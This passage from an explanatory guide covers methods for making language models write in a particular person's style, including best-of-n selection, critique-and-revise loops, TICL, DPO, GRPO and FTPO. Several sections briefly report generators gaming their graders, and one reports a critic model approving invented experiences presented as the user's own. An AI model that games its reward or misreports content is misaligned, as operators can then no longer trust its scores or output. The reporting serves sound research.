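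Choosing among n drafts requires generating n times as much text and grading each draft. With 16 drafts, the editor discards 15 paragraphs. The wait hardly grows, because the generator can write all the drafts at once, but each additional draft helps less than the one before.

| Drafts (n) | Chance of at least one good draft | Win rate against a single draft, at most | KL divergence in nats, at most |
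|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 67% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 19% | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 56% | 94% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 96% | 98% | 3.17 |

When a grader picks the highest-scoring of n drafts, the win rate is how often that draft outscores one new draft from the same generator. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this rate can't exceed n/(n + 1). If there are no ties, each of the n + 1 drafts is equally likely to score highest, so the new one wins with probability 1/(n + 1). The win rate is based on the grader's own scores, so readers may notice a smaller improvement.

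The last column gives the usual bound on how far selection moves the output from the unsteered model's:

KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

The formula for KL divergence comes from ranking everything the generator might write by score. Best-of-n makes a draft that beats a share u of the others about n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. With four drafts, a median draft becomes half as likely and one at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely. KL divergence is the average logarithm of these multipliers over the drafts that best-of-n selects. It is measured in nats because the logarithm is natural.

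Earlier papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound, using a model with two equally likely outputs as a counterexample. Selection can at most make this model always produce the better output, a divergence of 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with the number of drafts. The formula is nearly exact for long texts, because the generator will almost never write the same paragraph twice. For a three-word headline, many of the drafts may be duplicates, and the formula may be far too high.

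The bound holds for any grader, so a bad grader can't move the output any farther than a good one with the same n. It also limits what selection can achieve. If only one draft in 1,000 sounds like the newsletter, a set of 16 will include such a draft just 1.6 percent of the time. Choosing among several short continuations at a time, instead of whole drafts, generally achieves a similar balance of reward and divergence with a tenth as many candidates, according to Beirami and colleagues. But the grader then has to judge unfinished text, as in FUDGE.

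### Choosing among edited versions

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested how well WQRM, their grader trained on professional edits, could choose among drafts. They started with 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy, half by GPT-4o and half by Llama 3.1 70B. They also trained both models on the LAMP editors' changes to list a draft's weak passages, write replacements and insert them.

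For each draft, the trained version of the model that wrote it produced 20 edited versions. WQRM scored them, and the researchers dropped any that scored below the original. Nine professional writers then ranked sets of three texts, with three writers per set. Each set contained the first draft, a randomly chosen edited version and the highest-scoring one.

The highest-scoring version had an average rank of 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the first draft. A random edit thus improved the average rank by 0.17 over the first draft, and choosing the highest-scoring version improved it by another 0.51. The grader may have contributed more than that, because the random edits had also passed its filter. The highest-scoring version had the best average rank in all three kinds of writing and for both generators.

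The writers preferred the text that WQRM scored higher in 66 percent of all pairs, and in 72.2 percent of pairs whose scores differed by more than one point. A newsletter editor could therefore rely on the grader when drafts' scores are far apart and read the closest candidates herself.

The nine writers were recruited through the mailing lists of graduate writing programs, and WQRM was trained on edits by students in such programs. The writers' agreement with the grader may partly reflect shared taste, and other readers might agree with it less often. The writers also didn't compare the edited texts with human work, which Chakrabarty and colleagues say is still far better.

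More detailed prompts may help as much as more drafts. When prompts contained 150 to 200 words of content instead of about 30, the newest models in the study, including GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached median WQRM scores of about 7 out of 10. Scores for short prompts ranged from 4.8 to 6.6. Writing students who worked from the detailed content scored 8.6.

### The revision loop

Best-of-n discards whatever the grader could have said about the losing drafts. A revision loop uses that information:

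1. Write a draft from the notes and save it as the current best.
2. Score the current best separately on each dimension, such as accuracy, tone and sentence structure.
3. Stop if every score meets its target or the rounds have run out.
4. For each weak dimension, quote the words at fault and explain what to change.
5. Write a revision from the notes, the current best and the critique.
6. Compare the revision with the current best, keep the better one and return to step 2.

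Scoring each dimension separately prevents a high score on one from hiding a low score on another. Quotations show the generator what to change, and a script can check that the quoted words are in the draft.

*Feedback Descent* (2025) builds its method around step 6. An evaluator compares each new candidate with the best so far, then explains why the winner is better and how to improve it. The method is for things that are easier to judge than to make. The paper's main example is code that draws a unicorn, but text in a house style can also be easier to judge than to write.

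### Two rounds on the library paragraph

The newsletter's original loop stopped when the library paragraph scored 0.84, although the paragraph wrongly said the roof came off. Suppose the editor now uses the fuller loop, in which an LLM judge checks the facts against the notes before comparing style. She sets a target of 0.85 on her trained grader and ends the loop after one rejected revision.

In the first round, the judge quotes "after the roof came off" and points out that the notes mention only repairs. The generator revises:

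"The library reopens on Monday after an eleven-week closure for roof repairs. The children's room stays shut until June."

The trained grader gives this 0.82, slightly less than before. The loop accepts it anyway, because it corrects a factual error.

The score is still below the target, so the judge writes another critique. It quotes "stays shut until June" and says that approved paragraphs often tell readers what they can do instead. The second revision reads:

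"The library reopens on Monday after an eleven-week closure for roof repairs. The children's room stays shut until June, but story time continues in the main hall."

The trained grader gives this 0.88, which meets the target. But story time isn't in the notes, so the loop rejects the revision, restores the previous version and stops. The software can then flag the paragraph for the editor, because the restored version scored below 0.85. A loop that used only the trained grader would have made the wrong choice both times.

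### PerFine

PerFine, a method from Maram and colleagues, writes reviews by repeatedly critiquing and revising a draft. It first retrieves up to four of the user's past reviews and up to four reviews of the same business, book or product by other people. Llama 3.1 8B writes a draft from these reviews, and a larger model, Qwen 2.5 14B, critiques it.

The critic must draw its comments on tone, vocabulary and sentence structure from the user's own reviews, and its comments on topic relevance from other people's reviews, which show what a review of this restaurant or book usually covers. After each revision, the critic keeps whichever of the last two versions is more likely to be the user's work.

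Another language model, Qwen 3 32B, scored each result against the user's real review. No human readers took part. On average, scores rose over the first three to five rounds and then leveled off. After five rounds, they had risen by 10 percent on Yelp, 8 percent on Goodreads and 13 percent on Amazon.

The critic and judge being from the same model family can't explain the whole gain, because OpenAI's gpt-5-mini was an even better critic than the 14B Qwen model. The Yelp score rose from 0.400 to 0.441 with the Qwen critic and to 0.466 with gpt-5-mini. When Llama criticized its own drafts, the score reached only 0.408.

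Sampling three revisions in every round and keeping the best raised the Yelp score from 0.441 to 0.449. It also used 36 percent more tokens, about 39,000 per review instead of 29,000. Maram and colleagues chose the version that used fewer tokens as their default.

Their detailed example, a review of an Asian fusion restaurant in Tampa, shows errors that the averages can hide. The critic's feedback wrongly listed the full bar and the child-friendly setting as missing from the second revision, and the parking as missing from the third. If the critic had been required to quote evidence for what was missing, a simple search of the draft might have caught these mistakes.

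The critic rejected the fourth revision and restored the third. Its feedback then called for details from other customers' reviews, such as an over-friendly waiter and trouble with reservations. The generator added both as if the user had experienced them. The critic's feedback on this final version approved the tone and described the content as matching the user's experience. But in the real review, the user called the waitress "very nice and helpful" and planned to come back.

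### Learning from failed drafts

PerFine starts over with every review. *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) instead uses trial and error to build a prompt that works for all of a writer's future pieces. Its method, TICL, starts with seven of the writer's texts and the task that led to each one.

The software sets aside one of the writer's texts and has the model do the same task, with some of the other texts as examples. The model then compares its attempt with the original, explains differences in features such as length, punctuation and voice, and judges whether the attempt fits the writer's style. If it doesn't, the software adds the failed draft and the explanation to the prompt. The software goes through the texts four times, periodically testing the prompt on two more texts and saving the best version. After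 that, each new piece takes only one generation, though the prompt is long.

The tests covered ten students who wrote emails and essays and ten journalists who wrote news articles. Given five samples of an author's work, GPT-4o judged which of two new texts was closer in style. The table shows how often it chose the imitation over the author's real text. In OPRO, the model rewrites its own instructions based on how earlier versions scored, here using a style embedding.

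| Method | GPT-4o, students | GPT-4o, journalists | Claude 3 Sonnet, students | Claude 3 Sonnet, journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 2.5% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| OPRO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Author's texts as examples | 21.0% | 25.5% | 43.5% | 53.5% |
| TICL | 31.0% | 28.0% | 54.5% | 57.0% |

TICL did best in every column. It also won between 53 and 91.5 percent of comparisons with DITTO, an earlier method that trains a smaller model on each author.

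The judge may have favored imitations that repeated an author's habits more regularly than the author does, so a win rate above 50 percent doesn't mean that Claude's writing was closer to an author's style than the author's own. Cho and colleagues also suspect that Claude had seen some of the news articles in training.

The researchers checked the judge on pairs of real texts, one by the right author and one by someone else. It was correct about 97 percent of the time for the 20 authors in the study, but the researchers had picked those authors because the judge recognized them best. The table therefore describes writers with unusually recognizable styles. Across all the journalists, the judge was correct 80.5 percent of the time when the other text was on a similar topic. Three people took the same test on student texts and were right 85 percent of the time, but they did not judge the imitations.

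TICL prompts don't transfer well between models. When GPT-4o used the prompt built with Claude's failures, its win rate on student writing fell from 31 to 18 percent, which was lower than when it used the author's texts alone. Anyone who switches models would probably have to rebuild the prompt. Smaller models, including GPT-4o mini, did poorly because they kept imitating the bad examples.

### A number, a fault or an example

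Feedback on the first library draft could take any of these forms:

| Feedback | What the generator receives |
|---|---|
| Number | 0.21 |
| Named fault | "Underscores the town's commitment to learning" comments on the news before giving it. |
| Contrast | An approved paragraph begins "The pool closes on Friday for new tiles." The draft begins with a comment. |

*Textual Self-attention Network* (2025) argues that a single score can't represent complex preferences and is easy to exploit, and it replaces the score with a written comparison of several drafts. OPRO's zeros in the TICL tests may not strongly support this argument, because the lack of samples of the author's prose could explain much of the failure. Cho and colleagues found that OPRO ended up with general advice, such as using simple sentences, and they thought this advice less useful than such samples.

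The evidence for telling a model what is wrong with its draft is better, though it comes from tasks other than style. *RefineBench* (2025) tested models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields. Most gained little from five rounds of correcting their own answers without help, but improved markedly when given specific feedback. Even models that reason before answering tended to keep fixing points they had already addressed.

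Comparing a draft with an example can show features that an editor can't name, but the generator may misinterpret the differences. With TICL, adding only the failed drafts raised each model's win rate on student writing by 2.5 points. Adding explanations too raised it by another 7.5 points for GPT-4o and 8.5 for Claude. *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) describes a similar choice between giving a model experts' written criticisms and only the answer they voted best. Votes take less time to collect, but the model must then infer why the answer won from general knowledge that may be wrong for the field. The newsletter editor could therefore pair an approved paragraph with one sentence about what to notice in it.

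### When to stop

Even perfect feedback doesn't guarantee a successful revision. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models writing tasks with rules that a script could check, such as an exact word count or a required word in a set position. The script reported every remaining violation after each draft, and each model could revise up to eight times.

Average success ranged from 17.4 percent for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0. Larger models didn't always do better, since Llama 3.1 8B reached 75.8 percent and Qwen3 32B only 56.0. Large gaps remained when different models revised the same drafts. If a loop keeps failing, the editor may need a different generator rather than a better critique.

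In 79 to 90 percent of failed loops, depending on the kind of rule, the model returned an earlier draft word for word. Among word-count tasks still unsolved after four revisions, those with more repetition were much less likely to succeed later. A repeated draft is an easily detected signal to stop, although this doesn't prove that repetition causes failure.

Jiang and colleagues also tried deleting the earlier drafts and feedback from word-count loops that had become stuck, keeping only the latest of each. The models stopped repeating themselves much more often, but final success rose by only 11 points for Llama 3.1 8B, to 22 percent, and by 5 points for GLM-4 9B, to 8 percent. On other tasks, this sometimes made repetition worse. Once a loop is stuck, the paragraph should probably go to the editor or to another model.

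Style has no measurable target, like a correct word count, that shows when to stop revising. PerFine's critic could reply that no further improvement was needed, but in the Tampa example it still recommended more detail about the food after the fifth round. Maram and colleagues list their fixed number of rounds as a limitation, since some drafts need fewer revisions than others. Stopping at the first rejected revision would have ended the Tampa loop before the over-friendly waiter appeared, but the same rule might stop too early on another draft. Chakrabarty and colleagues mention the risk that the generator in such a loop will exploit the judge's weaknesses, and further rounds give it more opportunities to do so.

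### One blogger's rubric

*steve-eval* describes how Krouse, founder of the coding website Val Town, used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to build a rubric for making AI drafts sound like him. Codex drafted the rubric from posts he had written and a couple he hadn't, scored all the posts, and revised the rubric based on the results. It repeated the scoring and revision until the rubric's scores reliably separated his writing from other people's.

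Krouse had added one rule himself. He only uses short dashes with a space on each side, so the rule took 14 points off any post that used dashes differently. A few hours later, the agent removed the rule because a post under his name broke it. Krouse then realized that a colleague had ghost-written that post, so the rule was correct and his reference set had the post mislabeled as his.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) uses a similar process to learn experts' criteria from their comments. One model uses the rubric to predict an expert's comment, and another compares the prediction with the actual comment and revises the rubric. The method stores each prediction with the criteria behind it, so the second model can identify which criterion helped or failed in each case. A record like this could also help a person find a bad label before it causes a model to remove a good rule.

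To write new posts, Krouse dictated his thoughts and gave the agent the transcript. The agent wrote a draft, scored it with the rubric and rewrote it until it scored above 90. He wrote two posts partly this way, but the drafts disappointed him and he rewrote many sections by hand. The rubric was trained to distinguish his posts from other people's, so a draft can score well by having his habits and still not be one he would want to publish.

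## How can a grader's preferences be trained into a model?

Training changes the generator's weights so that its first drafts come closer to the grader's standard. Choosing and revising drafts has to be repeated for every new paragraph because it leaves the generator unchanged. An operator can fine-tune the generator on drafts that the grader accepted, train it on pairs of better and worse drafts, or have it write new drafts throughout training and use the grader's scores as a reward.

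### Fine-tuning on accepted drafts

The simplest method is to generate many drafts, as in best-of-n, and train the generator on the ones the grader accepts. Suppose the newsletter editor has 200 old sets of notes, and the generator writes ten drafts from each. If one draft in 20 is good enough and the grader accepts exactly those, she gets 100 paragraphs out of 2,000. A training program then adjusts the generator's weights to make each token in those paragraphs more likely after the tokens before it.

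Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a model only on generated outputs that pass a filter. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used it to prepare a grader for creative writing. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet critique and score 1,000 pairs of texts, each in both orders, and kept a pair only if both critiques favored the text that people had preferred. Half the pairs passed. A strict filter gives better training examples but fewer of them.

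The generator learns nothing from the rejected drafts. If an accepted paragraph contains "vibrant", training makes "vibrant" more likely, and rejected paragraphs that contain the word don't make it less likely. An accepted draft that scored 0.81 also counts as much as one that scored 0.95.

### Learning from better and worse drafts

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on pairs of texts in which one is marked as better. A grader can supply these pairs by scoring several drafts written from the same notes and pairing the best with the worst. The editor could also pair each paragraph she has corrected with its original, marking her version as the better one.

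DPO scores each draft by how much training has changed its probability:

s(draft) = β × ln(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the draft's probability under the model in training, p_old is its probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and β is a setting. As in a pairwise grader, the Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between the two drafts' scores into the probability that the better draft wins. Training adjusts the weights to raise this probability. At the start, both scores are zero, so the probability is 50 percent. Suppose training then makes the better draft three times as likely as before and the worse one a third as likely. With β at 1, the probability rises to 90 percent, and the pair has little further effect on the weights. With β at 0.1, it rises only to 55 percent, so training keeps widening the gap between the drafts' probabilities. Raising β therefore limits how far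 training can change the model, and so how much the model can learn.

The gap can also grow while both drafts become less likely. The formula would give the same result if the generator became half as likely to write the better draft and an eighteenth as likely to write the worse one. Paech and colleagues cite earlier research in which DPO lowered the probability of preferred texts and reduced the variety of the output.

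### Training on the score itself

In reinforcement learning, the generator keeps writing new drafts, and the grader scores them as it goes. The usual aim is to maximize

average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

The KL divergence penalizes moving away from the starting model. For any β, the best model multiplies each draft's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. One extra point of reward makes a draft 7.4 times as likely relative to the others when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. Solving this formula for r gives DPO's score plus a constant that cancels when one draft's score is subtracted from another's. DPO therefore aims for the same result using a fixed set of pairs.

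Reinforcement learning approaches the best model in small steps, using samples because nobody can score every possible paragraph. It improves on training with a fixed set of pairs because the grader scores what the generator writes now, including kinds of drafts the starting model never produced. However, it takes more computing and gives the generator many chances to learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write stories this way, and the grader's score kept rising after the score on an outside benchmark had begun to fall.

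### Only differences within a group count

Many recent systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). One example is *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* (2025), which aims at the styles of authors whose work is in the public domain. In GRPO, the generator writes a group of drafts from the same prompt, and the software converts each draft's reward into an advantage:

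A_i = (r_i − mean) / sd

A draft's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, with both calculated only from the scores in that draft's group. If four drafts score 6, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. Training makes every token of the best draft more likely and every token of the worst one less likely. The two drafts that scored 7 have no effect. A cap on each update prevents sudden large changes.

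Scores of 86, 87, 87 and 88 would give the same advantages, so a grader can score far too high without doing any harm, provided it inflates all four drafts' scores by the same amount. But if all four drafts score 7, the generator learns nothing from them, even if they are all bad.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. Scores of 6.9, 7, 7 and 7.1 again give advantages of −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, although a gap of 0.1 may be just noise in the grader. Baldo and colleagues leave out the division, so these scores would give advantages of −0.1, 0, 0 and 0.1.

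As training goes on, the scores within a group can grow more alike, which slows or stalls learning. *POLARIS* (Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by adding a human-written story to each group of five machine-written ones. An LLM judge scores all six with the same rubric. A story's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, with both statistics taken only from the machine-written stories. For example, if four drafts scored 6, 7, 7 and 8, a human story that scored 9 would have an advantage of 2.8. The method multiplies the human story's advantage by a factor that rises to 0.4 over the first 15 steps, which would reduce 2.8 to 1.1. The human story then pulls the generator toward it without dominating the group.

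In one study, researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 1,388 stories from published anthologies. In a blind evaluation, people preferred the trained model to the original and rated it about as highly as a version of Qwen three times its size. That comparison tests the whole training method, including the judge's rubric, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the human-written stories.

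### Final Token Preference Optimization

GRPO applies one score to all the tokens in a draft. If the best of four drafts happens to contain "vibrant", training makes that word more likely too, and corrects this only if drafts containing it tend to score lower in other groups. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), which Paech and colleagues developed to remove overused phrases, trains on one position in the text at a time.

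Each training example contains an unfinished text, one rejected token and several accepted ones. The unfinished text might be "Once upon a time, Princess", with "Elara" as the rejected token and "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde" as the accepted ones. The Antislop sampler creates these examples automatically. Whenever it goes back to remove a banned phrase, it records the token that began the phrase and the plausible alternatives at that point.

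The main part of the loss compares the tokens' logits. For each accepted token, the gap Δ is its logit minus the rejected token's logit, and the loss is

ln(1 + e^(m − Δ))

where m is the margin by which the accepted token should win. The program averages this loss over the accepted tokens, using weights that shrink as each one approaches the margin:

w = (m − Δ) / m, limited to the range from 0 to 1

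The default margin is 2. In the newsletter example, the generator gave "vibrant" a probability of 0.5, "warm" 0.3 and "quiet" 0.2. With "vibrant" as the rejected token, the log-probability gaps are −0.5 for "warm" and −0.9 for "quiet", so both get full weight. A word's weight falls to a half when it leads "vibrant" by 1, and to zero when it leads by 2. If both words lead by 2, the probability of "vibrant" has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.06, and this part of the loss no longer affects training.

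Two further terms anchor the logits to their original values. The first lets the logits of the rejected and accepted tokens move freely within a small range, then adds a penalty that grows with the square of any movement beyond it. The second penalizes any movement in the logits of the rest of the vocabulary. Both terms work on logits because changing one token's probability necessarily changes the others', so a penalty on probabilities would put pressure on words unrelated to "vibrant".

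Paech and colleagues trained Gemma-3-12B with FTPO and with DPO on the same token pairs. GPT-5 judged general writing quality, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged long stories. Variety was measured from vocabulary, on a scale where the untrained model scores 100.

| Training | Patterns banned | Reduction | Quality | Long stories | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101 |
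| FTPO | 4,000 | 90% | 67.3 | 49.4 | 98 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91 |
| DPO | 4,000 | 81% | 58.2 | 34.8 | 82 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74 |

FTPO removed 83 to 92 percent of the banned patterns and kept quality close to the baseline. DPO removed fewer of them and reduced quality more, especially in long stories.

How much quality a model loses under DPO depends partly on β, which was 0.1 in these runs. In a separate test with 1,000 banned patterns, raising β to 1 kept the loss of quality under 1 percent, but DPO then removed only 75 percent of the patterns, compared with 94 percent for FTPO. The test used DPO on single tokens, so it is weak evidence of how well DPO learns from whole drafts.

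FTPO's safeguards limit damage to the model. Raising the margin to 16, which in practice switched off the stopping rule, removed 98 percent of the patterns, but the model's quality score fell to 20 and it began repeating single words. Removing the anchor on the rejected and accepted tokens lowered the quality score to 40. Making that anchor much stronger protected quality but removed only 56 percent of the patterns. Llama 3.3 70B was more easily damaged than Gemma, so the researchers trained only its output layer and removed 66 percent of the patterns.

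### A pairwise grader as the reward

FTPO suits faults that can be listed. For writing quality in general, Jia and colleagues at Alibaba used a pairwise grader. Given two texts, it states principles for judging them, writes a critique and scores each text from 0 to 10.

GRPO needs a separate score for each draft, but one adaptation uses comparisons instead. The software picks one draft at random from each group as a temporary reference. A draft that beats the reference gets an advantage of 1, and any other draft gets −1. If the reference is unusually good or bad, nearly all the drafts get the same advantage, which teaches the generator little. The software therefore discards a group of 16 when the advantages of 13 or more drafts match.

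Writing-Zero is Qwen3-32B-Base trained this way, with no earlier fine-tuning on examples of writing. For comparison, the same base model was also trained using GRPO and a scalar grader.

| | Scalar grader | Pairwise grader |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's accuracy on creative writing pairs | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Mean length of the trained model's responses | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Mean length of redundant self-explanation | 417 | 58 |
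| Score on in-house test | 2.83 | 3.84 |
| Score on WritingBench, a public benchmark | 8.87 | 8.29 |

Redundant self-explanation is text in which the model explains how well its answer meets the request. It made up 22 percent of the average response after training with the scalar grader and under 5 percent after training with the pairwise one. It accounted for about three-fifths of the difference in length between the two models' responses.

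The less accurate grader produced the model with the better in-house score. The other model's higher WritingBench score is misleading, because some of its responses had become gibberish. A grader's accuracy on a fixed set of pairs evidently doesn't show how well it will work once a generator trains against it. But the two runs used different training algorithms, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the grader.

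Jia and colleagues ran these tests themselves, mostly on Chinese writing, and the in-house score comes from another grader they trained. Their human evaluation used a second pair of models, which had learned from examples before reinforcement learning. Reviewers rated 28 of 166 responses better with the pairwise method, 18 worse and 120 about the same. Chance could easily produce a margin that small. The advantage over the same model before reinforcement learning was clearer, with 47 responses rated better and 13 worse.

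### Turning an expert's critiques into a cheaper grader

Reinforcement learning can use hundreds of thousands of scores, far more than any editor could supply. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) had an expert critique a small number of drafts and used the critiques to improve a cheaper grader, which then scored the rest. In their main experiment, the small model Qwen3-8B both wrote 1,000-word stories and served as the cheaper grader, while Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the human expert.

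One version of the method works as follows:

1. The generator writes new stories, and the expert critiques and scores them.
2. A strong model reads ten stories with the expert's and the cheap grader's assessments, then writes a rubric to bring the cheap grader closer to the expert. It does this 20 times, with different results.
3. The researchers test each rubric on up to 800 stories that the expert has scored and combine the best three.
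4. The generator trains for 50 steps on the cheap grader's scores.
5. The expert scores 100 new stories. If its scores have fallen noticeably, the process returns to the first step. Otherwise, training continues.

According to the prompt for writing rubrics, the two graders need to agree only on advantage. If the expert gives four stories 60, 70, 70 and 80, and the cheap grader gives them 26, 27, 27 and 28, GRPO treats both sets of scores the same. A rubric for training can therefore leave out what makes a story worth 70 and focus on what makes one story better than another.

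Training directly on the expert's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100. Ye and Benton treated this gain as the maximum and measured how much of it the cheaper methods achieved.

| Method | Share of the gain | Expert assessments needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader with the expert's prompt | 8% | A few, to decide when to stop |
| Cheap grader with rubrics | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
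| Cheap grader fine-tuned on critiques, small set | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Cheap grader fine-tuned on critiques, large set | 100% | 3 times fewer |

Rubrics helped, but almost all the improvement came in the first round. Once the generator had trained against one rubric, new rubrics did little to correct the cheap grader. In a second experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI research. Rubrics achieved about 35 percent of the possible gain, no better than the 39 percent from the cheap grader with its original prompt. Fine-tuning the grader achieved the full gain with a tenth of the expert assessments.

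The written critiques were important to that success. When Ye and Benton fine-tuned the story grader on the expert's scores alone, the generator began exploiting it within 200 steps of every update. With the same amount of data, a grader trained on the critiques alone did as well as one trained on both critiques and scores. This suggests that an editor's sentence explaining why a paragraph fails is more useful for training a grader than a mark out of 10.

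The rubric method needs fewer expert assessments, but it still used about 3,000, mostly to test rubrics and check progress. That number is practical for a model, but a person spending ten minutes on each would need 500 hours. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice, and a human expert's judgments might be harder to imitate than Claude's.

### Separate rewards for style and content

When a single reward combines style and accuracy, a gain in style can hide a loss of accuracy. The newsletter editor's loop produced a paragraph with an invented story time, and her style grader gave it 0.88, compared with 0.82 for the accurate version. Suppose a second grader gives 1 to a paragraph that matches the notes and 0 to one that doesn't. If the reward is 95 percent style and 5 percent accuracy, the invented version scores higher, 0.836 to 0.829. With equal weights, the accurate version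 scores higher, 0.91 to 0.44.

Li, Nham and colleagues (2025), in *Dr Genré*, trained a text-rewriting model with three separate rewards. The agreement reward measures how well a rewrite follows the instruction, which may ask for a different style. The coherence reward measures whether the new text is internally consistent, and the conciseness reward penalizes unnecessary changes to the original. Training uses a weighted sum of the three, with a KL penalty, and the weights depend on the task. For example, agreement has more weight for casual requests to change particular details in an email than for requests for a new style.

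The researchers had a larger model score ten rewrites of each text, then trained the agreement and coherence graders on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. They measured conciseness with a simple formula that counts changed words.

The table compares four ways of training the model on requests for a new style. Agreement and information retention range from 0 to 1, and the last column shows the amount of editing relative to the length of the original text.

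| Training | Agreement | Information retained | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.916 | 0.891 | 0.108 |
| One pass-or-fail reward | 0.904 | 0.926 | 0.250 |
| Three rewards, same weights for every task | 0.943 | 0.917 | 0.120 |
| Three rewards, weights set by task | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.154 |

Rewrites followed instructions more closely when the weights were set by task than when they were fixed, but they kept slightly less of the original information. Training with the single pass-or-fail reward kept the most information but produced rewrites almost twice as long as the others. Separate rewards let the operator see the conflict between style and content and choose a balance, but they don't remove it.

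On the task of correcting factual errors, fine-tuning on examples lowered the coherence score from 0.64 to 0.54, and reinforcement learning with the three rewards brought it back to 0.64. All these results come from automatic raters and formulas, and the models belong to Google's older PaLM 2 family.

### Training or steering at use time

Training costs more than best-of-n at the start but less for each paragraph afterward. Rajendhran and colleagues spent about $400 on computing and $60 on the judge for each training run, which took two days on four processors. If best-of-n generates 16 drafts per paragraph at a tenth of a cent each, the 15 discarded drafts cost 1.5 cents, and a $460 training run pays for itself after about 31,000 paragraphs. That would take almost 60 years for a newsletter with ten paragraphs a week, but just over three days for a company that generates 10,000 product descriptions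 a day.

A trained preference stays in the model wherever it runs. Training can also change more than a better prompt can. Ye and Benton found no improvement when they used expert feedback to revise the story-writing prompt without changing the weights. But an operator who replaces the model has to train the new one, though they can reuse the reference set and perhaps the grader. Training also requires access to the weights or a provider that offers training as a service.

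Steering at use time is much easier to undo than training. If the editor decides that "vibrant" is acceptable, she can delete it from her list, and the next draft may use it. How an operator undoes training depends on how it was done. Paech and colleagues trained an adapter, a separate set of weights added to the original ones, which an operator can remove. Baldo and colleagues updated all the model's weights, so undoing their training requires a saved copy of the original. Either way, undoing the training removes everything the model learned in that run, including the changes worth keeping.

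More training does not reliably repair a generator that has started to exploit its grader. Ye and Benton found the effects difficult to reverse, so they checked the expert's scores regularly. An operator who trains a model should therefore save copies of it during training. The editor could start with a ban list and best-of-n, and keep the accepted and rejected drafts. She could consider training only if those drafts show a stable preference and she has enough work to justify the cost.

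## How close can these methods come to one writer's style?

The answer depends on how one measures the match. The usual measure is a same-author score, which a style embedding or authorship classifier produces by comparing the imitation with the writer's real texts. Interpreting the score requires two reference points, the average for the writer's other texts and the average for texts by other people. Suppose the newsletter editor's paragraphs have an average similarity of 0.80 to one another, and paragraphs from other newsletters average 0.50 against hers. A draft that scores 0.65 is then halfway between other people's writing and her own. Her own paragraphs score below 1 because her style varies from week to week, so a draft that scores 0.95 is probably exaggerating her habits.

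A draft can also get a high score by copying, as many of Gemini 3 Pro's imitations did in Gupta and Ishihara's test. A script can search for runs of eight words that appear in both the draft and the samples but not in the notes. It will sometimes flag a sign-off the editor always uses, so someone has to look at the matches. The draft also has to keep the facts in the notes, which a same-author score doesn't measure.

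The most direct test uses people who know the writer. The editor could give a regular subscriber ten unpublished paragraphs, five hers and five imitations, and ask which are which. A subscriber who was only guessing would get about half right.

### Where metrics and readers disagree

Jangra and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 which of two texts was closer in style to a sample of fewer than 1,500 words. They gave the same task to simpler metrics, including StyleDistance, a style embedding, and BLEU, which counts the word sequences that two texts share.

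| Metric | Texts from different genres | Same genre, different authors | Both texts by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96.1% | 80.7% | 67.8% |
| StyleDistance | 92.6% | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| BLEU | 86.9% | 70.0% | 63.1% |
| Best combination | 96.7% | 80.2% | 69.3% |

In the last column, where guessing would score 50 percent, the embedding does worse than a count of shared words. Combining several metrics hardly improves on GPT-4.1 alone.

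These figures show how often a metric identified the right source, not how often it agreed with readers. A writer's unusual piece may sound less like her than a good imitation does. In a small side study, Jangra and colleagues found that human annotators agreed with one another at a rate of 0.78 for preferences about content, 0.64 for style and 0.40 for how useful the text was. No metric can match every reader's sense of style if readers disagree this often.

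### Guiding a model with 16 comments

*Learning to Generate Text in Arbitrary Writing Styles* (Khan, Wang and colleagues, 2023) takes its target style from 16 Reddit comments by one person, about 1,100 words in total. Its method, StyleMC, converts the comments into a style embedding and uses it twice.

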